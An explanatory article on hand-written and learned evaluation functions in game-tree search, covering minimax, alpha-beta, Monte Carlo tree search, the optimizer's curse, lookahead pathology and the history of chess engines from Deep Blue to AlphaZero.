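# Hand-Written and Learned Evaluation Functions in Search: Where Errors Enter and Whether Search Amplifies Them

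## What is an evaluation function, and why does search need one?

An evaluation function scores a situation without playing it out to the end. In a chess program, it takes a position and returns a number, high if White stands better and low if Black does. A program that plans by search generates the available moves, the replies to each, and so on down to some limit. It then scores the positions at that limit and works back from the scores to choose a move. People can write the evaluation function from what strong players know, or a machine can learn it from data. Either way, the score is an estimate, and its errors pass up the tree of moves towards the final choice. Researchers disagree about whether strong search makes those errors worse, and whether this affects learned evaluations more than hand-written ones.

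### Why search cannot run to the end

In principle, a program could play chess without estimates by following every line of play to its end and working backwards to find whether each position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, calculated that with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each side, there are some 10^120 lines of play. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary with the right move for every position would need roughly 10^43 entries.

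A game that lasts d moves, with b legal moves per position, has about b^d possible sequences of moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put b at 35 and d at 80 for chess, and b at 250 and d at 150 for Go. That gives about 10^124 sequences for chess and 10^360 for Go.

Smaller games can be solved. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that Othello, with about 10^28 positions, is a draw under perfect play. The proof used an evaluation function only to guess which positions were worth solving exactly. When an exact result contradicted a guess, the program added more positions to its list, so bad guesses added computing time but did not invalidate the proof. For chess, which starts with 32 pieces, exact knowledge covers only endings. Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement from February 2026, describes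 tables for a large subset of practical positions with eight pieces on the board, and those alone take up 63 TiB.

So a chess or Go program has to stop searching before the game ends and score the position it has reached. The score can be crude because search makes up for part of what it misses. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives a position in which White can checkmate on the next move. A simple evaluation that counts pieces and looks at where they stand returns −55 for White, or about half a pawn behind. A search three half-moves deep with the same evaluation finds the mate.

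### One small tree, scored in two ways

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the four resulting positions from White's point of view. The scores in this example are invented.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

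Minimax assumes best play by both sides. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, and White plays A. Plain averaging gives A 2.5 and B 5, so White plays B, even though a competent opponent would never make the reply that raises B's average. Programs that average reduce this problem by examining good replies more often than bad ones. If nine of every ten looks at each move go to Black's better reply, A averages 2.1 and B averages 1.8, so White plays A again. Even then, the score at the top of the tree comes from a single leaf under minimax and from a blend of many under averaging, which affects how errors spread.

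Alpha-beta search returns the same answer as minimax with less work. Suppose the program has searched A and found that White can get 2. It turns to B, and the first reply scores 1. Black can therefore hold B to 1 or less, so White will not choose it, and the program can skip the remaining reply whatever its score. The method is named after two numbers the program tracks: alpha, the best score White is already sure of, and beta, the best score Black is already sure of. In Klein's test position, the method cut the node count from 46,828 to 9,050. The saving depends on examining good moves first, so chess programmers put much of their ingenuity into ordering moves.

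### Monte Carlo tree search

This approach worked poorly in Go for decades. Go has too many possible moves, and it has no simple measure like counting pieces, because a large group of stones is worth nothing if the opponent can capture it whole. The method that worked was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree selectively and averages the scores found below each move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each pass through the tree, or visit, into four steps.

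1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree, at each position taking the move that a selection rule ranks highest, until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Evaluation: it scores the new position. Early versions had no evaluation function at all and played random moves to the end of the game instead. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program in the 2016 article, gave equal weight to a neural network's score and the result of one fast playout.
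4. Backup: it passes the score back up the path and updates the average and the visit count of every move along it.

The usual selection rule is PUCT, which *OptionZero* (2025) states in one line. In position s, the program takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average score of all visits through move a, from the viewpoint of the side to move. P(s,a) is the move's prior probability, which comes from a policy network, a neural network that suggests likely moves. N(s,a) is the number of visits to the move so far. The sum over every legal move b gives the total number of visits from s. The constant c_puct sets how strongly the program explores. A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, and the bonus shrinks as the move gets more visits. At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the most visited move,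 because visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average scores.

The prior strongly influences which moves this formula selects. Suppose c_puct = 1, the favourite move has an average score of 0.2, and the policy network gives a better move a probability of one in a thousand. If unvisited moves start with a Q of zero, the program visits the favourite about 42,000 times before it first tries the better move. The method converges on the minimax value given unlimited visits, but a real search can run out of visits before it tries the better move.

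### Hand-written and learned evaluations

The classic hand-written evaluation is a weighted sum, v(s) = w·φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that describe the position, its features, and w is a list of weights. The program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the evaluation of Stockfish, then the champion chess engine, in these terms. Its features included material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. (Stockfish later moved to a small neural network, NNUE.)

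Shannon's 1950 formula is simple enough to calculate by hand. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point, and each legal move adds a tenth. A player who is a bishop ahead, but has two doubled pawns and five fewer legal moves than the opponent, scores 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Anyone who doubts the total can see which term to dispute. Shannon held that such principles are only statistically valid and that probably all of them have counterexamples.

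A learned evaluation replaces the sum with a value network, a neural network that takes in the position and outputs v, its prediction of the result. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, gets its training data from self-play, that is, games against itself. When a game ends, the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce (z − v)², the squared gap between result and prediction, over a great many positions. (The full training loss has two more terms, one for the policy network's output and one that discourages large weights.)

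Squared error pulls the prediction towards an average. If the network cannot tell ten positions apart, and the player to move won seven of those games and lost three, its best prediction is v = 0.4. That average depends on how the training players actually played. The AlphaGo article says that Silver and colleagues would have liked the value under perfect play, but trained the network on the value under play by their strongest policy network. If the training players habitually misplay some kind of position, the labels record the results of the misplay.

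Evaluation functions range gradually from hand-written to learned. In the table, the features become less handmade from top to bottom, and learning from games begins in the third row. The table draws on the AlphaZero and AlphaGo papers and on Shannon.

| Evaluation | What goes in | How it computes the score | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon's formula | handmade chess features | weighted sum | Shannon's rough estimates |
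| Stockfish in 2016 | handmade chess features | weighted sum | manual and automatic tuning |
| Meep (chess) | handmade chess features | weighted sum | self-play, from random weights |
| NeuroChess | 175 handmade features | neural network | training on game results |
| AlphaGo | stones plus some handmade Go features | neural network | results of self-play games |
| AlphaZero | the board and the state of the rules | neural network | results of self-play games |

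Meep, which used features chosen by people and learned weights, beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. AlphaGo's network took as input the number of liberties of each group (the empty points next to it) and the outcome of ladders, a type of forced capture. KataGo, a later Go program that learned by self-play, has similar inputs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the 2019 paper on KataGo, reports that these game-specific additions made learning noticeably faster but accounted for only a small fraction of the program's total improvement.

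Evaluation functions can sensibly be classified by how they turn features into a score. An evaluation is learned if a neural network trained on data computes the score, even if people chose some or all of the network's inputs. It is hand-written if people chose and coded both the features and the formula that combines them, even if a computer tuned the weights. By this definition, Meep is hand-written and NeuroChess is learned. Comparisons between the two kinds seldom isolate this difference, because networks also take longer to run. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second in its match with Stockfish, which examined 70 million.

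### The evaluation is not the objective

The objective is what the agent is meant to achieve, and the evaluation only estimates progress towards it. AlphaZero learned its evaluation, but the rules of the game fixed its objective. The rules determine the result, z, of every training game, and during search they score any line that reaches the end of the game. Training and search therefore keep receiving correct results even when the evaluation is wrong. People still choose part of the objective. AlphaZero, for example, scores a draw halfway between a win and a loss, which would be the wrong objective for a player who needs only a draw to take the title.

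Many tasks have no rules that determine z. Nobody can write a rule that scores how helpful an answer is, for example, so developers collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good an output or outcome is. The search then optimizes an estimate of the true objective. A chess search that reached the end of every line would not need an evaluation function, but even a complete search with a reward model relies on the model's scores, so searching deeper cannot correct their errors.

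### Where errors enter

A bad final choice can come from any of six places, and only some of them have to do with whether a person wrote the evaluation function or a machine learned it.

1. A wrongly stated objective. The designers may specify the wrong goal, or a reward model may predict human judgement badly. Flawless search and a flawless estimate of progress do not help.

2. Missing features. In a blocked position against Hikaru Nakamura in 2008, the chess engine Rybka was ahead in material, avoided a draw by repetition and lost, because its evaluation misjudged the pawn structure. The gap can be hard to name, let alone fill. Klein retells a story from the author of the engine Shredder, who asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves and got the answer "Nah, you just don't play like that".

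3. Thin training data. AlphaGo's value network at first trained on complete human games, in which neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share one result. It memorised the results: its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then took 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the errors came out at 0.226 and 0.234.

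4. A policy network that hides good moves. AlphaGo searched better with a policy network trained on human moves than with a stronger one trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves. Alpha-beta engines take a comparable risk with some of their shortcuts. Null-move pruning, for instance, assumes that passing would be worse than the best real move, which is false in positions where every move does harm.

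5. Search that stops too early. If the last move in a line is queen takes queen, a count of the pieces shows one side a queen ahead, although the other side recaptures at once. Chess engines therefore continue through captures until the position is quiet, a remedy that goes back to Shannon.

6. A wrong model of what actions do. AlphaZero has the exact rules. Its successor MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), predicts the consequences of each move with a trained network, and a mistake near the top of the tree carries over into everything below it. Hand-built models fail too. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, spent weeks getting it to recognise en passant captures correctly, and at one stage had to hunt down a bug that made a queen appear in the corner of the board.

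## How can search shrink or magnify an evaluation's errors?

Search shrinks an evaluation function's errors when it reaches positions that are easier to judge, and magnifies them when it picks the highest of many unreliable scores to pass up the tree. Which effect is larger depends on the game and on the pattern of the errors.

### Why looking ahead usually helps

A line that reaches the end of the game gets an exact score. In chess, this matters long before the program has searched every line, because one forced mate settles the position however the evaluation scores the other lines.

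Positions further down the tree also tend to be easier to judge. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, points out that each move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so the positions just below an even one are close to even, while those further down may be clearly won or lost. For example, if the evaluation's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where positive numbers favour White, then the evaluation favours the wrong side 31% of the time when a position is truly worth 0.1. With the same error distribution, it favours the wrong side only about 0.13% of the time when the position is worth 0.6.

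Minimax itself can also reduce error. If the best move is scored too low, the second-best move may score higher and bring the parent's score closer to its true value. When two moves are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the standard deviation of the higher score is 83% of a single score's. The higher score is also too high on average, by 0.56 of a single score's standard deviation. That shift does little harm if it is the same for every position at the same level, because the program only needs to find the move with the best score.

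### The optimizer's curse

The upward shift is a form of selection bias. Even if every score is right on average, an option is more likely to come first when its error is positive, so the winning score tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out their short proof. Let c be the option with the highest score and t the option with the highest true value. The score of c is at least as high as the score of t, and the true value of c is at most the true value of t. Therefore

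score(c) − value(c) ≥ score(t) − value(t)

The scores do not affect which option is t, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the overestimate of the chosen option, must therefore average zero or more.

Smith and Winkler calculated how much the chosen option's score is too high, on average, when the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normal. The excess is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It then grows more slowly, reaching 3.85 with 10,000 options.

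Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, because the best one then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the article, give figures for three options spaced evenly apart. With no gap between their true values, the overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations and the program picks any given option a third of the time. With gaps of one standard deviation, the overestimate is 0.54 and the program picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original article had put the overestimate for gaps of one standard deviation at only 0.22, because of an error in the simulation.)

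A wide search can choose the wrong option as well as overestimate the one it chooses. Suppose one option is worth 0.6, all the others are worth 0, and each score has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Worthless options | Average score of the best-scoring worthless option | Chance of choosing the good option | Average score of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
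|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 90% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 68% | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 21% | 0.79 | 0.12 |

From the top row to the bottom, the winning score rises and the true value of the choice falls. The evaluation is equally accurate in all three rows, but the wider search creates more chances for a large error, so the search usually picks a worthless option. This is amplification, in which more search with the same evaluation leads to choices with lower true value. Researchers who study reward models call the same pattern over-optimisation.

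A policy network can limit the damage by discarding options before the program scores them. If it discarded 9,900 of the 10,000 worthless options and kept the good one, the chance of a correct choice would rise from 21% back to 68%, but if it discarded the good option, the chance would be zero.

An overestimate alone does not show amplification, however. Suppose the options' true values also vary, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. On average, half of a high score then reflects true value and half is error. The best-scoring of 10 options has an average score of 0.44 and an average true value of 0.22. For the best-scoring of 10,000, the averages are 1.09 and 0.54. The overestimate more than doubles, yet the choice is much better. Wider search helps here because some of the extra options are truly good, whereas in the first example they were all worthless.

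Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and use Bayes' rule to combine it with a prior estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards that estimate. If every option has the same prior and the same normal error, all the scores move towards the prior by the same proportion and their order doesn't change. The program makes the same choice, but with a more realistic forecast of its value. The choice can change when some scores are less reliable than others, but this correction requires knowing which ones. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where the necessary probability distributions would come from.

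### Shared errors, rare errors and averages

An error that all options share, such as scoring every position 0.3 too high, does not change their ranking. Smith and Winkler use a simple example to show how correlation between errors weakens the curse. Two options are equally good, and each is scored too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the program has a 75% chance of choosing an overrated option, because it does so whenever at least one score is too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the bias disappears.

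Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko found something similar in the chess ending of king and rook against king, as Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) report in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. Deeper search could choose better moves even as the scores it passed up the tree became less accurate. It shifted the scores of competing positions by similar amounts, so their order stayed the same.

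The cancellation fails if only some of the options share the error. Suppose the evaluation adds 0.7 to every position of one kind, such as blocked positions. This doesn't affect a choice among blocked positions. But in the example above, a worthless blocked position would be chosen 64% of the time over an open one worth 0.6. This can happen even in a narrow search, because one such option is enough.

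The size of the largest errors also matters, and the standard deviation can hide it. Suppose that 99% of scores are right and the rest are wrong by 2, half of them too high and half too low. The standard deviation is again 0.2. With 10 worthless options, the program picks the good one 95% of the time, slightly more often than with normally distributed errors. With 100, it picks the good one 60% of the time. With 10,000, around 50 worthless options score 2, and the program picks the good one only when that option's score is 2 too high, which happens once in 200 times. An evaluation with rare but large errors can therefore do slightly better than one with normally distributed errors in a narrow search and much worse in a wide one.

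In this case Bayes' rule would change the choice, because someone who knew that true values never exceed 0.6 would recognise a score of 2 as an error and reject it.

Averaging k scores with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.2/√k, or 0.02 for 100 scores. If the program averaged 100 scores for each option, the highest result among 10,000 worthless options would be only 0.08 on average, and the option worth 0.6 would win practically every time. AlphaZero's developers similarly argued that a network's errors tend to cancel when MCTS averages its evaluations.

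But averaging does not reduce any error shared by all the positions below a move. If the shared error makes up a quarter of the variance, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 0.1, however many positions the program scores. The highest score among 10,000 worthless options then averages at least 0.39. Positions in the same branch of a real game have most of their pieces in the same places, so they are likely to share some errors.

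Averaging also gives weight to bad replies, so it can do more harm than good. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (1985), in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, compared minimax with an averaging rule that lies between minimax and treating scores as independent probabilities of winning. They used Pearl's game, an artificial game described below, and had the two methods play each of 1,600 random boards twice, swapping who moved first. Most boards favoured either the first or the second player, so the methods usually won one game each. In searches eight moves deep, one method won both games on 305 boards, and the averaging rule was the winner on 236 of those (77%). In Othello, though, one of their students found that minimax did markedly better.

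### Search over random scores

Selection bias can even be useful. Beal and Smith reported in 1994 that a chess program plays better when it gives random scores to the positions at the end of its search than when it picks moves at random, and that its play improves as it searches deeper. The scores contain no information about chess, so the advantage must come from the shape of the tree.

The highest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), and the lowest averages 1/(n + 1). Suppose White looks at each of its moves and every reply, and gives each resulting position a random score. Black will choose the lowest. A move that leaves Black 30 replies gets about 0.03 on average, while a move that leaves three gets 0.25, so White tends to restrict its opponent. If the search goes one level deeper, positions in which White has many moves get higher scores. The search in effect favors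 mobility, one of the terms in Shannon's formula, even though the random scores don't measure it. This helps in chess, where having more moves is usually good, but it would mislead a program in a game where it was not.

### When deeper search gives worse moves

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found mathematical models of games in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. A program that chooses badly at every depth shows this effect only if its choices get worse as it looks further ahead.

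As Luštrek describes it, Beal's model has only won and lost positions, and the evaluation mistakes one for the other with the same probability at every depth. Zuckerman and colleagues calculate how one extra level of search affects such an error when each position has two moves. The last column shows the result for an evaluation that is wrong 10% of the time.

| True situation of the player to move | What makes the backed-up score wrong | Chance of error |
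|---|---|---|
| Both moves lose | the evaluation misjudges at least one of them | 19% |
| One move wins | it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing move correctly | 9% |
| Both moves win | it misjudges both | 1% |

Search helps in the second and third rows and hurts in the first. If all of a player's moves lose but one is wrongly scored as a win, the maximum selects that score and the player appears to be winning.

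The overall effect depends on how common each row is. In a two-move game with independent results, balanced so that the odds stay the same from level to level, 38% of positions belong in the first row, 47% in the second and 15% in the third. One extra level of search then raises the average error from 10% to 11.7%. Small errors grow by a factor of about 1.24 per level. With five moves per position the factor is about 1.6, and with ten nearly 2. Judea Pearl similarly proved that, for a wide class of evaluations, the error must fall by more than half with each level of depth to avoid pathology in such games.

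In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that on infinitely many game trees, deeper search makes the decision increasingly random, as long as the search does not reach the end of the game. As the search takes repeated maxima and minima of the scores, all the moves become more likely to end up with the same score. When they do, the program has to pick one at random.

Those trees were abstract, so Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, studied a playable game that Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid with a 1 or a 0 placed at random on every square. The first player cuts the board vertically into equal sections and keeps one, the second player does the same horizontally, and they repeat this until a single square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1. An obvious evaluation counts the 1s left on the board.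 Nau found pathology with this evaluation even though it becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, then compared Pearl's game with a version that has the same moves but fills the board differently. In the second version, each branch of the tree gets a random +1 or −1, and a final square wins or loses according to the sum along its path. Squares that share most of their path therefore tend to have the same value. Nau simulated 3,200 games for each setting and measured how often the program picked a winning move over a losing one. These are the results with five moves per turn and seven turns left to play.

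| Search depth | Pearl's game | Version with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |

A coin toss would score 50%. Before depth 6, deeper search gradually reduces the small advantage that the evaluation gives in Pearl's game. At depth 6, the search gets close enough to the end for perfect play, and both versions score 100%.

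### Why real games mostly escape

Chess and draughts programs had been playing better with deeper search for years when these results appeared, so theorists had to explain why their models did not match practice. Nau's comparison suggests one reason is that, in chess, a single move changes little and a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. A program can therefore distinguish a good branch from a bad one by evaluating almost any position in it.

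Pearl offered another explanation. Real games can end early, and each early ending, which he called a trap, gives the search an exact score in the middle of the tree. Deeper search finds more traps, and their exact scores can make up for the errors that minimax adds.

Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, tested this idea by improving the evaluation without changing the search. Pearl's game has no early endings, but some unfinished boards are already decided. For example, a complete row of 1s wins for the horizontal player, and a complete column of 0s wins for the vertical player. Counting 1s misses these patterns and often gives a higher score to a board with more 1s in less useful places. Abramson's new evaluation gave boards with these patterns the highest or lowest possible score and counted 1s on all the others.

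Abramson compared two hand-written evaluations, a simple count and an improved version that gives exact scores to some of the positions that decide the game. He ran both on the same sets of 100 random games, with one player looking further ahead than the other. The exact scores removed the pathology wherever the simple count showed it, and they helped even on boards where it did not. In one 12-level game, a player who could see down to level 10 on the first turn won 66 of 100 games with the simple count and 90 with the improved evaluation.

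Luštrek replaced the wins and losses in Beal's model with real numbers, and its fixed chance of a mistake with normally distributed errors. The pathology disappeared. Deeper positions were more often clearly won or lost, so the evaluation confused the two less often, and this outweighed the growth of errors through minimax. This explanation doesn't require neighbouring positions to be similar or games to end early. When he allowed only a few distinct values, the pathology came back, because repeatedly taking maxima and minima eliminates the extreme values until only two are left.

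Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together in simulations and experiments on real games. Pathology is more likely and more severe under three conditions:

- there are many moves per turn
- nearby positions have weakly related values
- the evaluation has few distinct scores

According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study found that deeper search improved play overall in its chess endings but worsened it in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions, an effect called pathology. The study also found pathology in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. Kalah, an African board game that the researchers had modified to allow more moves per turn, was the first real game to show pathology throughout.

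Pathology, where deeper search leads to worse decisions, can also occur with learned evaluations. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) reports that Vadim Bulitko observed it in the 8-puzzle with a neural network as the evaluation. In path-finding on maps from computer games, Luštrek found that pathology was common but mild, and that it arose partly because shallow searches replanned more often than deep ones.

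### Can more visits make MCTS worse?

These results concern minimax, and MCTS combines scores differently. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) tests whether MCTS can have the same problem, using UCT, a common form of MCTS that has no policy network. UCT's bonus for exploring a move is c·√(log n / m), where n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of visits through the move, and c sets how strongly the program explores.

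Their artificial games contain only won and lost positions. In a won position, one move always keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability called the critical rate. If the rate is 0, every move keeps the win, and if it is 1, only one does.

To make the leaf scores realistic, Nguyen and Ramanujan collected about 100,000 chess positions by each of two sampling methods and recorded the scores that Stockfish 13 gave them without any search. They switched off the engine's neural network, so the scores came from its hand-written evaluation. They grouped the scores by whether a search 20 half-moves deep found the position winning or losing, then gave each position in the artificial game a random score from the matching group. The errors therefore had a realistic distribution but, unlike those in chess, were independent from one position to the next.

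The main experiment covered two critical rates, three numbers of moves per turn, two sets of scores and five values of c. For every combination, UCT played 500 games with between 10 and 100,000 visits. Nguyen and Ramanujan compared how often it found the right first move with how often it did so after 10 visits.

At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions in every setting. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per turn and strong exploration. The effect almost vanished in an additional experiment at 0.5. Alpha-beta search had the same problem in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. UCT had almost no trouble with Pearl's game, which is very difficult for minimax, though the researchers could only test small boards.

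They also proved that at a critical rate of 1, UCT can get worse with more search even if the evaluation is perfect. Take a game with two moves per turn, and compare the positions below the right first move with those below the wrong one. These are the shares of positions that are truly won for the player who is choosing:

| Moves after the first | Below the right move | Below the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
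| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |

The gap halves with every level. If a program explores all moves about equally, its averages will come mostly from deep positions, and the two first moves will look the same. Minimax with the same perfect scores would choose correctly at any depth, so the error comes entirely from averaging over moves that neither side should play.

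The theorem guarantees this only for extreme exploration, with c at least 330 for 100 visits, but in the experiments the problem appeared at much lower values. It is less clear how far the result applies to real games. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that 40% to 50% of their sampled chess positions had critical rates above 0.9, but many others later in the game had rates close to 0. Each artificial game, by contrast, kept the same rate throughout. The artificial games were also 50 moves deep, so the search reached few exact results. Programs such as AlphaZero concentrate their visits on moves to which the policy network gives high probability, which should keep them far from the uniform exploration in the proof.

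### The properties that matter

For a given game and search method, the effect of search on an evaluation's errors depends on whether competing options share an error, how often the error is very large, and whether it shrinks as the search approaches the end of the game. It also depends on whether the evaluation can recognise decided positions and has enough distinct scores to separate moves. The average error on a set of test positions shows almost none of this.

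None of these properties involves who or what made the evaluation. A hand-written evaluation that lacks a feature for blocked pawns and a network trained on too few blocked positions can both misjudge the whole class of blocked positions in the same direction, and search will affect both errors in the same way. The origin can still matter indirectly if hand-written and learned evaluations tend to make different kinds of errors. Whether they do has to be measured in actual programs.

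## What happened when chess engines replaced hand-written evaluation?

Chess engines used hand-written evaluations for decades. The strongest of them, Stockfish, switched to a neural network between 2020 and 2023 but kept its alpha-beta search, so its history is a fairly direct test of how a learned evaluation affects a program that searches tens of millions of positions a second.

### What hand-written evaluations missed

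*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes an evaluation function with about 8,000 features, most of which people devised and weighted by hand. The simplest is a particular piece on a particular square. A more elaborate one applies to a rook behind a pawn of its own side. If the pawn can capture an enemy pawn, it may soon leave the file, so the rook gets about half the value it would have on an open file. This feature was critical in the second game of Deep Blue's 1997 match with Garry Kasparov.

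Such a list covers only what its designers thought to include. Deep Thought 2, an earlier machine by the same team, had no feature for bishops of opposite colours. When each side has one bishop and the two move on different colours, neither bishop can challenge the other, and the side with extra pawns often fails to win. The engineers patched the gap in software. The patch slowed the machine and caused odd results where the software search handed over to the chips, but they kept it because the knowledge it added mattered more.

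Deep Blue lost its first match with Kasparov, in 1996, by 4–2. Campbell and colleagues concluded that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Several of the new features addressed specific problems seen in the Kasparov games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. An automated tool also found that the hand-tuned weights for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low.

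Errors in scoring fortresses are harder to fix. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break even with extra material. A weighted sum counts that material and gives the opponent a winning score. A deeper search usually returns the same score, because the extra material is still there ten moves later. The rules make the game a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, but that is 100 half-moves away when the count starts. In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every line to a depth of only about 12 half-moves.

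Designers could add patterns for drawn positions one at a time. Deep Blue's chips stored patterns from four common endings, such as rook and pawn against rook, and classical Stockfish could look up the best move in any position with six pieces or fewer. Neither method works for blocked middlegames, which have too many pieces.

### Threats just past the search limit

Other errors depend on where the search stops. Suppose White has an unstoppable win, but Black can first give a series of checks that White must answer. The checks use up the search depth, so the program doesn't see the win and rates Black's position as safe. This is called the horizon effect. It can lead a program to give away pieces for nothing, because each delaying move pushes the loss past the search limit. Deep Blue searched lines of forcing moves more deeply than others, and could follow some of them for about 40 half-moves.

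In the most common case, the search stops partway through an exchange of pieces. Shannon's remedy, now called quiescence search, is to keep searching through captures. At each step, the side to move can either try a capture or stop and accept the evaluation's score. For example, if material is level and White's queen can take a pawn defended by another pawn, a piece count straight after the capture gives White +1. Quiescence search includes Black's recapture, which lowers the score to −8, so White declines the pawn and the score stays at 0.

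Classical Stockfish ran a quiescence search at every leaf because, as Silver and colleagues explain, its evaluation was considered accurate only in positions with no unresolved captures or checks. This extra search also needs limits. On Deep Blue's chips, it could grow so large that the system abandoned any chip search of more than 8,000 positions and divided the work again in software.

None of this helps with a fortress. The position is already quiet, so quiescence search returns the evaluation's wrong score unchanged.

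### Anti-computer play

In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, written soon after the 1996 match, Kasparov recalls his shock when Deep Blue gave up a pawn in the first game for what looked like long-term pressure. He had thought no computer would do that. He later learned that the machine had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back. It did not need to understand the pawn structure, because regaining the pawn was within its search limit.

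For the rest of the match, Kasparov tried to give the machine nothing concrete to calculate. Without material to win or a king to attack, he wrote, a computer "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". He won three of the last five games and drew the other two. This is Kasparov's own explanation, and six games are too few to confirm it. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5 with its new evaluation, but it also had more than twice as many chips.

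Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 win over Rybka, listed among the notable games on the Chessgames page *Hikaru Nakamura*, is a clearer case. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. He is a national master who watched such games live, though he says his memory of them is slightly shaky. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. Nakamura let Rybka gain space until the pawns were completely blocked, then twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka was ahead in material but could not break through. As a draw under the fifty-move rule approached, it avoided the draw with a pawn move that opened the position, which was a serious mistake. (Klein says it was avoiding a repetition.) Nakamura then broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops for show, and checkmated Rybka on move 271.

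On Shannon's scale, winning a rook for a bishop or knight gains two pawns' worth of material, so doing it twice gains four. Almost every blocked position in Rybka's search had the same false advantage, so the error didn't affect how those positions compared with each other. But the draw was scored at exactly 0, several pawns below them, and the engine chose a bad move instead of the draw.

Rybka was also very short of time, so the game does not show how the engine would have played with a long search. But Copeland remembers several masters drawing with it in blocked positions, and by trial and error they found ways to beat it, because it repeated the same strategic mistakes from game to game.

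### AlphaZero's argument for averaging

In 2017, Silver and colleagues argued that a deep network can represent far more than a weighted sum but may also introduce "spurious approximation errors". They wrote that averaging in MCTS tends to cancel these errors, whereas alpha-beta search "propagates the biggest approximation errors to the root of the subtree".

This would help explain the poor record of network programs. NeuroChess, an early one, won only 13% of its games against the conventional program GnuChess. Later network programs did better, and DeepChess reached strong grandmaster level, but none could compete with the best engines. An alternative explanation is that networks were slower to run.

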